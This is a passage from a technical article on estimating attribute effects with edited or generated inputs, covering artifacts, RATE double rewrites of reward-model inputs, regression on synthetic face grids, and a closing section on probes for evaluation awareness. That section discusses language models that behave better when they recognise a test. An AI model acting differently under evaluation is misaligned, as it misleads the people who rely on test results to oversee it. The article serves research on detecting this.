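That cancellation can fail because the error also depends on the original image. Blur damages a sharp picture more than an already blurry one. If smiling faces come mostly from sharp, posed photographs and lose 0.1, while unsmiling faces lose only 0.04, the two measurements are 0.59 and 0.45, and their average of 0.52 is too high.

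A tester can instead compare two edited versions:

f(x̃(1)) − f(x̃(0)) = [f(x(1)) − f(x(0))] + e₁ − e₀

When both pictures are generated, any artifact that has the same effect on both cancels out in the comparison. This is why Goyal and colleagues got better estimates by comparing two generated pictures than by comparing an original with its generated counterpart.

### Models that learned to recognise inpainting

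Some models respond to artifacts. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, found this while trying to remove gender bias from COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. They used Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image diffusion model, to paint a new man or woman over the person in each picture, keeping the background. One training set combined every real picture with an inpainted version showing the other sex. Another contained only inpainted pictures, with a man and a woman for every background.

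Both sets have equal numbers of men and women, but in the mixed set, inpainting is a clue to gender. COCO has more pictures of men, so most of the added pictures show women. If the training pictures have the same ratio of men to women as the test pictures (2.3 to 1), about 70% of the women and 30% of the men in the mixed set are inpainted.

To see whether models used this clue, Hirota and colleagues had Stable Diffusion repaint a random body part, such as a hand or the head, in the test photographs, using the original captions. The people's sex stayed the same. The table gives the ratio of "man" to "woman" predictions before and after the repainting.

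| Model | Trained on real pictures | Trained on the mixed set | Trained on inpainted pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (classifier) | 3.5 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 1.5 | 1.9 → 1.8 |
| Swin-T (classifier) | 3.1 → 2.6 | 3.2 → 0.6 | 2.1 → 2.0 |
| ClipCap (writes captions) | 2.3 → 2.5 | 2.5 → 0.8 | 1.7 → 1.6 |
| BLIP-2 (writes captions) | 2.3 → 2.4 | 2.3 → 1.8 | 1.8 → 1.7 |

After training on the mixed set, ClipCap described men in about 71% of the real pictures but only 44% of the inpainted ones. The drop can't be explained by inpainting making some men look like women, because the descriptions from models trained on real pictures changed much less, and ClipCap's shifted slightly toward men. Descriptions from the models trained only on inpainted pictures also hardly changed. Those models had seen just as many artifacts, but the artifacts were equally common in pictures of men and women, so they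 didn't help predict sex.

If a tester used inpainting to turn photographs of men into photographs of women and showed both to the ClipCap model trained on the mixed set, the model would respond partly to the inpainting. The tester would then overestimate how strongly the model responds to a person's appearance.

The effect of artifacts also depends on the task. In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added noise to real photographs and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which kept the content roughly the same but introduced artifacts. They then trained an image model on the resulting images. Any amount of this processing lowered accuracy at telling aircraft types apart. Accuracy on the much broader categories of ImageNet, such as "tabby cat", barely fell until the noise strength reached 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

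This experiment was on training, so it doesn't measure how a finished classifier responds to the same artifacts. But a tester can use the same idea as a control by asking the editor for no change, as in the composition test, and comparing the classifier's outputs on the original and edited pictures instead of the pictures themselves.

### What if a detector finds no artifacts?

Another common check is to train a separate network to distinguish real inputs from generated ones. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, did this for a generator that redraws a chest X-ray as if the patient belonged to a different racial group. They wanted to use the redrawn scans to test whether diagnostic models depend on race. They note that such a model could mistake an artifact for a sign of disease.

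For each combination of original and requested group, they took 2,500 real scans from the requested group and 2,500 generated ones, all from healthy patients. They trained a ResNet-101, a standard image network, on 80% of these scans and tested it on 10%. They scored it by AUC, which is the AUROC from the previous section on a scale from 0 to 1, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Original group | Redrawn as White | Redrawn as Black | Redrawn as Asian |
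|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Black | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Asian | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Ma and colleagues conclude that the generator adds no systematic artifacts. They attribute the higher scores for scans that changed group to leftover features of the original group. They may be right, but leftover features are also an error in the counterfactual, and they could change a diagnostic model's output.

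Artifacts can affect the diagnostic model even when the detector's AUC is only 0.52. Suppose 4% of the generated scans have an obvious defect and the rest are perfect. The best possible detector would identify the defective scans and do no better than chance on the others, for an AUC of 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. If the defect always changed the diagnosis from "healthy" to "ill", it would raise the rate of "ill" diagnoses by four percentage points.

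More generally, a model's average predicted probability can differ between real and generated scans by at most 2A − 1, where A is the AUC of the best possible detector. This limit is 0.04 for an AUC of 0.52 and 0.16 for 0.58. But a ResNet-101 trained on 4,000 scans isn't the best possible detector, so the true limits may be higher. The diagnostic model may have a different architecture, much more training, and the ability to use details that the detector missed.

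A detector can also miss an artifact that would show up in a test that uses pairs. Suppose the generator makes every scan one unit brighter, while brightness varies between patients with a standard deviation of 20 units. A detector that judges scans one at a time by brightness alone would have an AUC of about 0.51. But every generated scan would be brighter than its original. If the diagnostic model responds even slightly to brightness, a statistical test on thousands of pairs would find a consistent difference in its output, and the tester might mistake this for an effect of race.

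Ma and colleagues' test avoids this problem because it compares generated scans with other generated scans. At a 5% significance level, it flagged about 96% of the strongly biased models and about 15% of the least biased ones. It's hard to say how many of that 15% were false alarms, since the least biased models may still have been biased. The researchers also used the generator's internal representation to measure each model's bias, so errors in the generator could have affected both the test and the bias measurements used to evaluate it.

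Even if a detector easily finds artifacts, the tested model might not respond to the features the detector used. The detector's AUC, whether high or low, is therefore indirect evidence about whether artifacts distort the measured effect, and the no-change control is more direct.

### A control that changed two things

Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, took more care than most to rule out artifacts. A diffusion classifier tries several captions for a picture and picks the one that helps a diffusion model most in predicting the noise added to that picture. Fathi and colleagues tested whether it assigns colours to the wrong objects. For example, given a strawberry and a banana, it might prefer "a yellow strawberry" to "a red strawberry". Their score is

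(share of wrong pairings − share of correct pairings + 1) / 2

so 0.5 means that both are equally common, and higher scores mean more bias. Here a wrong pairing is one that gives the fruit its neighbour's colour.

For most of their datasets, they used DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, to make pictures of single objects. They discarded any picture that lacked the intended attribute. They then used code to combine the rest into scenes, so that the generator couldn't influence the layout.

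They also considered whether the generator might leave a hidden signature that the classifier uses. The bias score was 0.714 for fruit in natural colours and 0.362 for fruit in unnatural ones, such as purple bananas. They argue that a hidden signature would also have been in the unnatural pictures, so the bias should have remained. Since the bias disappeared, they conclude that it comes from what the model has learned about the usual colours of fruit.

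The natural-colour pictures were real photographs, while the unnatural ones came from DALL-E 3, so the comparison changed the source of the pictures as well as the colours. The generated pictures also seem to have been easier to classify, because the classifier's accuracy on single fruits rose from 77.6% to 100%. Generating fruit in natural colours with DALL-E 3 would have separated the effect of colour from the effect of source.

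The bias was strong on photographs alone, so it isn't merely a product of generated pictures. There is also some evidence that it persists on generated pictures. OpenCLIP, the other model in the study, scored between 0.59 and 0.75 on generated pictures of objects with their usual shapes, materials and other attributes. The diffusion classifier scored only between 0.45 and 0.54 on the same pictures, so it is unclear whether the bias persists for that model.

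### Rewriting a text twice

Reber and colleagues developed a way to cancel artifacts without first listing them. They apply it to reward models, which score a language model's responses during training as a stand-in for human preferences. The method, RATE (rewrite-based attribute treatment estimator), has a language model rewrite each response to change the attribute, then rewrite the result to change it back. It compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original.

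Let R(x, y) be the reward for response y to prompt x, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets the attribute to w. For a response that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0))

and for a response that lacks it,

R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

In both cases the difference is the reward with the attribute minus the reward without it. RATE averages these differences over all responses. It can also average them separately for responses that had the attribute and responses that lacked it.

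To show when this works, Reber and colleagues divide a response into the target attribute W, features Z that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and features ξ that it may change, such as spelling. They make two assumptions:

- **The direction of the rewrite doesn't matter.** Each rewrite replaces ξ with a random draw from the same distribution, whether it adds the attribute or removes it.
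- **The reward is additive.** It equals A(x, W, Z) + B(x, ξ), so correct spelling adds the same amount to a positive review as to a negative one.

For a response that has the attribute, let ξ₁ be the spelling and other changeable features after the first rewrite, and ξ₂ those after the second. The difference between the rewards is

[A(x, 1, Z) + B(x, ξ₂)] − [A(x, 0, Z) + B(x, ξ₁)]

Since ξ₁ and ξ₂ come from the same distribution, the two B terms are equal on average and cancel. This leaves A(x, 1, Z) − A(x, 0, Z), the effect of changing the attribute alone. By the theorem, if the reward is bounded and the responses are a random sample that includes responses with and without the attribute, the estimates are unbiased and their typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses.

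With a single rewrite, the difference would also include B for the original's spelling minus B for the rewriter's spelling. Reber and colleagues present the theorem only as a proof that imperfect rewrites can give correct estimates under some conditions.

### The typo experiment

One test of the method used an attribute that should hardly affect a reward model, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. Only the reviews that started with a vowel had typos added, and GPT-4o then rewrote the reviews to change this attribute. GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, even when told to change nothing else.

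In one example, a review began "It wsa great to see" and had typos in 30% of its words. Its reward was −7.6. The first rewrite began with "Great", and the second began with "It was great" and had no typos. Both rewrites had a reward of −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an estimated effect of starting with a vowel of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. Comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

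The same pattern held across the dataset. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from a single rewrite and from comparing the two groups of reviews became more negative, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

In a second experiment, the researchers measured the effect of a review's length on a classifier that judges whether the review is positive. They selected reviews so that length and sentiment became increasingly correlated, until every positive review was long and every negative one short. The classifier stayed the same, so its response to length should have too. RATE's estimate stayed near zero throughout. The estimate from a single rewrite was also small but drifted downwards, and the plain comparison of long and short reviews changed a great deal.

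RATE is also cheap. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

### Do reward models prefer longer answers?

Reber and colleagues found that the "length bias" often reported in reward models, a preference for long answers, may come mainly from comparing longer answers with shorter ones that also differ in other ways. For several leading reward models, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than the plain difference in reward between long and short answers. NCSOFT had built one of these models to correct biases in another, FsfairX, including its supposed preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the new model reduced this preference less than it had seemed to, and it may have begun to penalise complexity by accident.

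The paper prints eight answers from an online question forum, with rewards from a third model, ArmoRM, for each original and both rewrites. Eight answers are too few to establish an average effect, but they show how much the second rewrite can matter. With one rewrite, the longer version had the higher reward in all eight cases, by an average of 0.019. With two, it had the higher reward in five cases, and the average difference across all eight was only 0.002. Several of the short originals had missing capitals or run-together lists, which the rewriter cleaned up as it lengthened them.

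However, the finding depends on what counts as length. Shortening an answer removes information, and the rewriter can't reliably restore it. When it lengthened a shortened answer about moving from the website Digg, it added that this "was quite a journey". RATE therefore partly measures the effect of padding. Long answers written by people may contain more facts and examples, and a reward model could score them higher for that reason. A small RATE estimate is good evidence that the reward model doesn't give higher rewards for padding, but long answers may still get higher rewards in practice. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear how a reward model's response to an attribute affects a language model trained with that reward model.

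### What remains after two rewrites?

If the assumptions fail, comparing two edited versions leaves an average error of

E[e₁] − E[e₀]

where E is the average over all the inputs. This is zero when adding and removing the attribute cause equal errors. It isn't zero when another attribute moves with the target.

Suppose an image editor blurs every picture, which lowers the classifier's score by 0.1, and also adds make-up whenever it adds a smile and removes the make-up when it removes the smile. In the earlier example, make-up raises the score by 0.2. For unsmiling faces without make-up, the errors are:

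| Error | Smile added (e₁) | Smile removed again (e₀) | Left in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Make-up | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Total | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

If the true effect is 0.49, one edit gives an estimate of 0.59 and two edits give 0.69. The second edit makes the estimate worse here because the blur had been offsetting part of the make-up's effect. By contrast, attribute amplification would largely cancel if it made a man's face more masculine by the same amount whether the editor added or removed the smile.

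Whether a change counts as an error also depends on which effect we are measuring. For a direct effect, the raised cheekbones that come with a smile are part of e₁, and editing twice doesn't remove them.

The next table shows examples from the paper of how this happens in text. It includes the typo review and three chatbot responses that GPT-4o rewrote to change their sentiment. ArmoRM scored the three responses on a much smaller scale, so only the two estimates within a row can be compared.

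| Text | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | Estimate from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film review with typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
| Question about "task rabbit" | 0.077 | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| What a criminal justice degree offers | 0.107 | 0.039 | 0.109 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| Recommendation of a fish soup | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0.002 | 0.052 |

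In the second row, the chatbot had asked what the user meant by "task rabbit". When asked to make this reply more positive, GPT-4o explained the term instead, and the explanation stayed in the second rewrite. Comparing the two rewrites therefore removes most of the benefit of answering the question from the measured effect.

In the third row, the more negative version changed what the degree can do into what it is "unable to" do. That changes the facts as well as the tone, and the second rewrite changed both back. The two estimates are almost equal because the facts changed along with the sentiment in both rewrites.

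The last row has a different problem, which is that the original was mislabeled. It called bouillabaisse a great example of a seafood soup but was labeled as negative in sentiment. The first rewrite kept the praise, and the second called the soup disappointing. The larger estimate is arguably better because it compares real praise with real criticism. Neutral questions cause a similar problem. After two rewrites, a question about folding clothes had become one about whether they should be "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues advise checking for such cases and using only datasets in which the attribute is well defined.

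Additivity can fail too. Suppose a reward model adds two points for a friendly tone in a well-spelled answer but only one point in an answer full of typos. If the originals are full of typos and the rewriter corrects them all, the RATE estimate will be two points, which is correct for the rewritten answers but twice the effect for the originals.

The proof also assumes that a second rewrite is no more polished, on average, than a first. If the second rewrite adds polish that raises the reward by a further 0.3, the estimate will be 0.3 too high for responses that originally had the attribute and 0.3 too low for those that lacked it. These errors cancel in the overall average if the two groups are the same size. But they create a difference of 0.6 between the groups' estimates, which a tester could mistake for a real difference in the attribute's effect.

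### Do artifacts vary with the attribute?

Two edits are therefore enough only if the model responds equally to the artifacts in both versions. It might not, because the editor has to generate hair to add a beard and generate the chin underneath to remove one.

In *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence from networks designed to recognise generated faces. They chose 25 attributes in groups such as hair type, age and make-up, and requested four faces with each of the 46,656 possible combinations from two generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion. They then ran five detectors on the faces and measured how each attribute affected the detection rate when the other requested attributes stayed the same.

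Detection rates differed by about five percentage points for some attributes. Baldness and the absence of make-up each made a statistically significant difference in eight of the ten combinations of detector and generator. But the detectors often missed different faces, and the effects of the attributes were at most weakly correlated between detectors. Lamsaf and colleagues conclude that the differences come from the detectors, not the generators.

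That conclusion doesn't quite follow, because each detector might look for a different kind of trace, and each kind might vary with the attributes in its own way. Whatever the cause, if networks respond so differently to the same generated faces, one detector's failure to find artifacts is weak evidence of how another network will respond.

Detection rates could vary even if the artifacts don't, because a detector might rate bald people as less likely to be generated in real and generated pictures alike. Lamsaf and colleagues found many of the same biases on real photographs from CelebA, which suggests that such a bias explains part of the difference. To isolate the response to artifacts, one would subtract the detector's average score for real bald people from its average score for generated ones, do the same for people with hair, and compare the two results.

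A tester can make a similar comparison with the model under test by using the editor to give each face the expression it already has. If this lowers the average score by 0.10 for smiling faces and by 0.04 for unsmiling ones, then e₁ − e₀ is about −0.06, and comparing two edited versions will understate the effect of smiling by about 0.06. The correction is only approximate, because an editor may leave fewer traces when the expression stays the same. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the detector did slightly better on scans whose group had been changed than on those whose group had stayed the same.

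## What can be measured when several attributes change together?

A tester can still use an editor that adds make-up along with some smiles, provided someone records which faces got the make-up. The tester labels every attribute that may have changed and estimates all the effects together, a method called regression adjustment. In its simplest form, it fits the equation

output = b₀ + b₁ × smile + b₂ × make-up + b₃ × cheekbones + error

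where each b is the change in output that goes with one attribute when the other labelled attributes stay the same.

The earlier classifier gives 0.4 for a smile, 0.3 for high cheekbones and 0.2 for make-up. Suppose an editor adds smiles to unsmiling faces without make-up. It also adds make-up to 30% of the faces and raises the cheekbones in 50%, although real smiles would raise the cheekbones in only 30%. The estimated effect of smiling depends on which labels go into the regression.

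| Labels in the regression | Estimated effect of smiling | What the estimate includes |
|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.61 | The smile, the extra make-up and the raised cheekbones |
| Smile and make-up | 0.55 | The smile and the raised cheekbones |
| Smile, make-up and cheekbones | 0.40 | The smile alone, which is the direct effect |

No row gives the correct total effect of 0.49, because the editor raised too many cheekbones. But the tester can calculate it from the last regression and the known effect of real smiles on cheekbones: 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.49.

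### Grids of synthetic faces

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used this approach to test classifiers that label faces as male or female. They generated 5,000 random faces with a GAN and paid online workers to rate them for perceived gender, skin colour, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up and smiling. Like Denton and colleagues, they then used linear models to find an editing direction for each attribute. They did not use a trained classifier for the ratings because its tendency to confuse attributes would have carried over into the directions.

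Some directions still overlapped. Shortening the hair, for example, also made faces look more masculine. The researchers therefore adjusted each direction so that moving along it would not change the predicted ratings of the other attributes. Suppose the code has only two numbers, the hair direction is (1, 0), and the gender direction is (0.6, 0.8). One step along the hair direction changes predicted gender by 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 times the gender direction leaves (0.64, −0.48). Moving that way still changes the hair but not predicted gender, because 0.64 × 0.6 − 0.48 × 0.8 = 0. The adjustment reduces unintended changes but doesn't rule them out, because the picture may change in ways that the linear models miss.

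For each of 1,000 starting faces, they then generated eight versions covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Workers rated these 8,000 pictures too, and the researchers used those ratings, not the generator's settings, as the truth. In one case the generator was set to produce a woman, but people saw a man. The study's 520,000 ratings took about ten hours to collect and cost about $6,200, at 1.2 cents each.

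Removing children, teenagers and faces that looked fake or ambiguous left 5,335 pictures. A logistic regression predicts from the labels whether a classifier will misclassify a face.

### Skin colour or hair length?

An earlier study had tested commercial systems on the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of portraits of members of six African and Scandinavian parliaments. The systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on anyone else. Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two classifiers, which showed the same pattern on a re-creation of that benchmark. On the synthetic grids, however, skin colour had a negligible effect on errors. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects.

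Balakrishnan and colleagues think the difference comes mainly from hair. Almost none of the lighter-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits have short hair, so a classifier that mistakes short-haired women for men will make more of its errors on darker-skinned women. The results from the portraits suggest adding darker-skinned women to the training data. The results from the grids suggest instead adding short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with more children and teenagers.

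The result from the portraits still holds after the grid experiments. The darker-skinned women in those portraits got worse results, whatever the reason, and someone deciding whether to use the system needs to know that. The grids address the cause, and only for two research classifiers. Their generator was also trained on mostly white faces, so its darker-skinned faces may lack some of the variety that causes errors on real ones.

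The researchers list three conditions for reading a coefficient as a causal effect: a linear model must fit reasonably well, the regression must include every relevant attribute, and it must leave out anything that the attribute of interest affects. The third condition applies to total effects, since including the cheekbones in the regression gives the direct effect instead, as the table above shows.

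### Do two faces show the same person?

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the design to systems that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They made 100 sets of six faces, with one face for each combination of two genders and three racial groups (Black, East Asian and White). They then varied each face's pose, lighting, age and expression one at a time, which gave 10,200 pictures.

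The researchers used these pictures to form 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. The pictures didn't show real people, so the researchers used human judgements as the correct answers. Nine people rated each pair on a scale from "likely same" to "likely different", and the researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest ratings and averaged the rest. They collected 555,000 ratings in total, including those of single pictures.

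All three recognition models tested made the fewest errors on White faces. One did especially badly on Black women when the pose changed, and all three did worst on Black men when the age changed. Pose and expression affected the models more than lighting and age did. People rated the pairs about equally similar in every group, which counts against the possibility that the results might arise because the generator draws Black faces that resemble one another more closely.

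Liang and colleagues used the labels to check the edits and to supply the right answers, but not to adjust for off-target changes. If their expression edits also made faces look slightly older, any effect of the apparent age would be included in the measured effect of expression. They also used trained classifiers to find the editing directions, which the 2020 study had avoided.

### Later uses of the design

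Both studies are now mainly of historical interest as evidence about face systems, but researchers have kept using their design. *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) used the 2023 faces to measure how closely CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, associates each face with phrases such as "a photo of a friendly person". Smiling changed the associations more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. These rankings depend partly on the size of each change, since smiling, age and lighting have no common unit. *GANDiff-FR* (Reaj, Fahad and Das Gupta, 2025) used 10,000 synthetic faces to test face recognition and attributed 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, a figure that also depends on the range of lighting chosen.

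*StylisticBias* (Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues, 2026) generated 500 faces and made about 50 edits to each. It then asked six models that accept pictures and text to choose between descriptions such as "wealthy" and "poor". About 15 attributes accounted for nearly 80% of the total change in the answers, and clothing style had the largest effects. People reviewed 90% of the pictures and approved 98% of those they reviewed, and the researchers regenerated those that failed.

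The clothing result needs some caution because each comparison changes the framing as well as the clothes. The original pictures show only head and shoulders, while the clothing edits show the whole body. If full-body pictures get fewer favourable answers whatever the person wears, the comparisons will understate the benefit of smart clothes and overstate the harm of worn-out ones, just as blur distorted the effects of adding and removing smiles. Kolli and colleagues did find sharper effects for negative cues such as worn clothing. Comparing two full-body pictures of the same person in different clothes would remove this problem. Regression couldn't remove it from the existing comparisons, because the framing changes every time the clothing does.

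### How correlation increases uncertainty

A regression can separate smiling from make-up only by using faces where one doesn't predict the other. If their correlation is r, the make-up label predicts a share r² of the variation in smiling, which leaves 1 − r² to work with. The variance of each estimated effect therefore grows by

1 / (1 − r²)

which statisticians call the variance inflation factor. The table assumes that half the faces smile and half wear make-up.

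| Correlation | Faces in 1,000 with only one of the two | Variance grows by | Standard error grows by | Faces needed to match 1,000 uncorrelated ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 250 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1,300 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 2,800 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 10.3 | 3.2 | 10,300 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 50.3 | 7.1 | 50,300 |
| 1 | 0 | No limit | No limit | No number is enough |

Balanced grids help because they keep r close to zero. Adjustment then has to deal only with whatever correlation the generator adds.

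With more than two attributes, r² becomes the share of one attribute's variation that all the others predict together, which can be much larger than the share any one of them predicts alone. Penn State's *Detecting Multicollinearity Using Variance Inflation Factors* gives an example where six measurements predict blood pressure. Weight has a correlation of 0.875 with body surface area, which alone would give a variance inflation factor of about 4.3. The actual factor for weight is 8.42 because the other measurements also help predict it.

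The combined effect of two attributes becomes easier to estimate as their correlation, r, increases. If the estimate of each separate effect has a variance of 1 when r = 0, the variance of their sum is 2/(1 + r), which falls from 2 at r = 0 to about 1.03 at r = 0.95. The combined effect of smiles and make-up can therefore be estimated precisely even when the effect of each is very uncertain.

### What to report when two attributes always change together

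Suppose an editor adds make-up whenever it adds a smile, and the score rises by 0.6 after the tester adjusts for the cheekbones. The smile could account for 0.4 of the rise and the make-up for 0.2, but splits of 0.6 and 0 or 0.1 and 0.5 fit the result equally well. Statistics notes from the University of Notre Dame describe the standard error in this case as infinite.

Software may still report separate effects. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, would give each attribute about 0.3 because an even split has the smallest penalty, but nothing in the data supports that split. Balakrishnan and colleagues used the same kind of penalty in their logistic regression, and beards and make-up remained strongly correlated with gender in their grids. Their division of the effect among gender, beards and make-up is therefore less certain than their finding that skin colour had little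 effect.

The tester can safely report that adding a smile and make-up together raises the score by 0.6. This joint effect is often enough, for example if the two will also appear together wherever the classifier is used. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) similarly distinguishes between natural and isolated effects in text. The natural effect of humour in a film script includes the effects of optimism and other qualities that usually come with it. The isolated effect is the difference between scripts with and without humour when their other qualities have the same distribution.

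A second option is a range that follows from a stated assumption. If make-up never lowers the score and adds at most 0.25, the effect of the smile lies between 0.35 and 0.60. Lin and colleagues give a general formula for features that the analyst left out:

estimate ± σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

Here σ is the typical error in predicting the output, and ν measures how unevenly the attribute is spread across otherwise similar texts. The analyst chooses C_Y and C_D, which describe how much the missing features could add to predictions of the output and to the weights used for adjustment. Suppose σ is 0.3 and C_Y × C_D is 0.05. The range is ±0.03 if similar texts have the attribute half the time (ν is 2) and ±0.15 if they have it 99% of the time (ν is about 10).

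Choosing C_Y and C_D is partly guesswork, but one can calibrate the choice by leaving out features known to matter. Lin and colleagues did this with Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs. The lower end of the range stayed above zero even when they hid the drug names, body weights and words such as "loss". But the ordinary confidence interval still included zero, so one must still allow for sampling error when using the range.

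The third option is to restrict the claim to cases where the attributes vary separately. If the editor adds make-up only to bare faces, it changes only the smile on faces that already wear make-up. The tester can report an effect of 0.4 for those faces, but applying it to bare faces requires assuming that the effect is the same. Similarly, suppose every funny review in a collection is favourable, while serious reviews can be favourable or unfavourable. The tester can measure what humour adds to favourable reviews, but not what it would do to an unfavourable one.

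### Too many controls

Nobody can list everything that changes when a language model rewrites a text, so researchers often adjust for an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the whole text. But the embedding usually records the attribute under test too. Two texts with the same embedding then almost always have the same value of that attribute, so few pairs are left for measuring its effect. Irrelevant words can cause a milder version of this problem. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (2025) notes that they increase the variance of the estimate even when the effect is identifiable in principle.

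In *The Confounder Trap*, Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) measured the problem in simulated documents where the true effect was 0.5. They summarised each document by its mix of topics, two of which defined the attribute. A document counts as "extreme" in the table if the controls predict its attribute with a probability below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Controls | Average error of the regression estimate | Extreme documents |
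|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | – |
| All topics | 0.019 | 99.98% |
| All topics, after erasing whatever predicts the attribute | 0.110 | Almost none |
| Topics learned after deleting the words that define the attribute | 0.009 | 1.7% |

Erasing everything that predicts the attribute was as bad as not adjusting at all. If favourable reviews are more often about books, a review's subject predicts whether it is favourable, so erasing every predictor also erases the subject, which is what needs to be adjusted for. Deleting only words such as "loved" and "hated" preserves the subject. This works best when a known list of words defines the attribute, which is seldom true of politeness or confidence.

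Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, faced the same problem with texts they produced by strengthening a chosen feature inside a language model. They acknowledge that this changes other things too, and the full embeddings predicted the feature's strength almost perfectly. To address this, they subtract from each number in the embedding the part predicted by the feature's strength. In simulations, this gave much less error than using the full embeddings.

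But those simulations calculated the outcomes from the embeddings that remained after the subtraction. Any average difference that the subtraction removed therefore couldn't affect the outcome, as it could in a real experiment. If strengthening the feature also made texts longer and readers preferred longer texts, the method might remove the difference in length from the controls but leave its effect in the estimate. Neubrander and colleagues' result for erasure suggests this is a serious risk.

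### What adjustment misses

Regression can't adjust for a change that nobody labelled. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening men's hair sometimes added a beard, which they had labelled and could adjust for. Turning darker-skinned men into women also tended to add earrings, but they noticed this only after collecting the labels. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise these women, which would hide some of its difficulty with their faces. Hausladen and colleagues found small differences in brightness between the racial and gender groups in the 2023 faces but did not correct them.

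Adjusting for an attribute using inaccurate labels corrects for only part of its change. In the first example, the editor added make-up to 30% of faces. If annotators miss half of it, about 18% of the edited faces labelled as having no make-up do have some. The estimated direct effect of smiling is then 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.18, or about 0.44. Averaging more ratings helps if annotators miss make-up on different faces, but not if they all miss the same faint make-up.

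Annotators may also share an association between attributes. Suppose they tend to see short-haired faces as male, and a classifier ignores hair. The classifier will disagree with them more often about short-haired women, so the regression will show an effect of hair length on its "errors" even though only the annotators used hair. Balakrishnan and colleagues would count these disagreements as errors because they define the right answer as what people perceive. To find out whether the classifier uses hair, one would have to run the regression on its output instead of its disagreements with annotators. People are also better at telling apart faces from their own group, and Liang and colleagues couldn't ensure that their annotators came from different parts of the world.

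Finally, a single coefficient can hide an interaction. If darker skin raised the error rate by two percentage points for short-haired people and lowered it by two for long-haired people, a balanced grid would give an average effect of zero. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that the effects of skin colour and hair length were not additive, so their negligible average effect for skin colour may hide such differences. Hausladen and colleagues found that smiling strengthened CLIP's association with competence most steeply for Black women.

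A tester can add a term for each interaction, such as b₄ × smile × make-up, but estimating it requires faces with all four combinations of smile and make-up. The 2023 faces include every age with only one expression, so the tester can't use them to find out whether the effect of a smile depends on age. The amount of data needed to cover every combination, as Lamsaf and colleagues did, grows quickly with the number of attributes. A smaller grid can cover the interactions that seem most likely to matter, and the tester can report each effect with the values of the other attributes at which it was measured.

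## What does this mean for testing deception and evaluation awareness?

Researchers can also use a grid of attribute combinations to test probes inside language models. They have done this for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to its behaviour with real users. Developers could use a probe that detected this recognition to identify which results to distrust. But test questions often have a rigid format, such as four options labelled A to D, while real users tend to write informally, so a probe that separates tests from real use may have learned only the format.

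### Crossing context with format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, built a grid that crosses a prompt's context (test or real use) with its format (benchmark or casual). It has four groups of prompts:

- **Tests in benchmark format** come from three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and maths.
- **Tests in casual format** are opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue.
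- **Real requests in casual format** are first messages from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots.
- **Real requests in benchmark format** are ShareGPT messages that a language model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrote as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems.

The standard way to train a probe for evaluation awareness is to compare benchmark questions with ordinary user messages. Devbunova did this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, after matching prompt lengths. She then trained another probe on all four groups, so that format no longer predicted context. The table gives the percentage of each group that each probe labelled as tests.

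| Training data | Tests, benchmark format | Tests, casual format | Real requests, casual format | Real requests, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user messages | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

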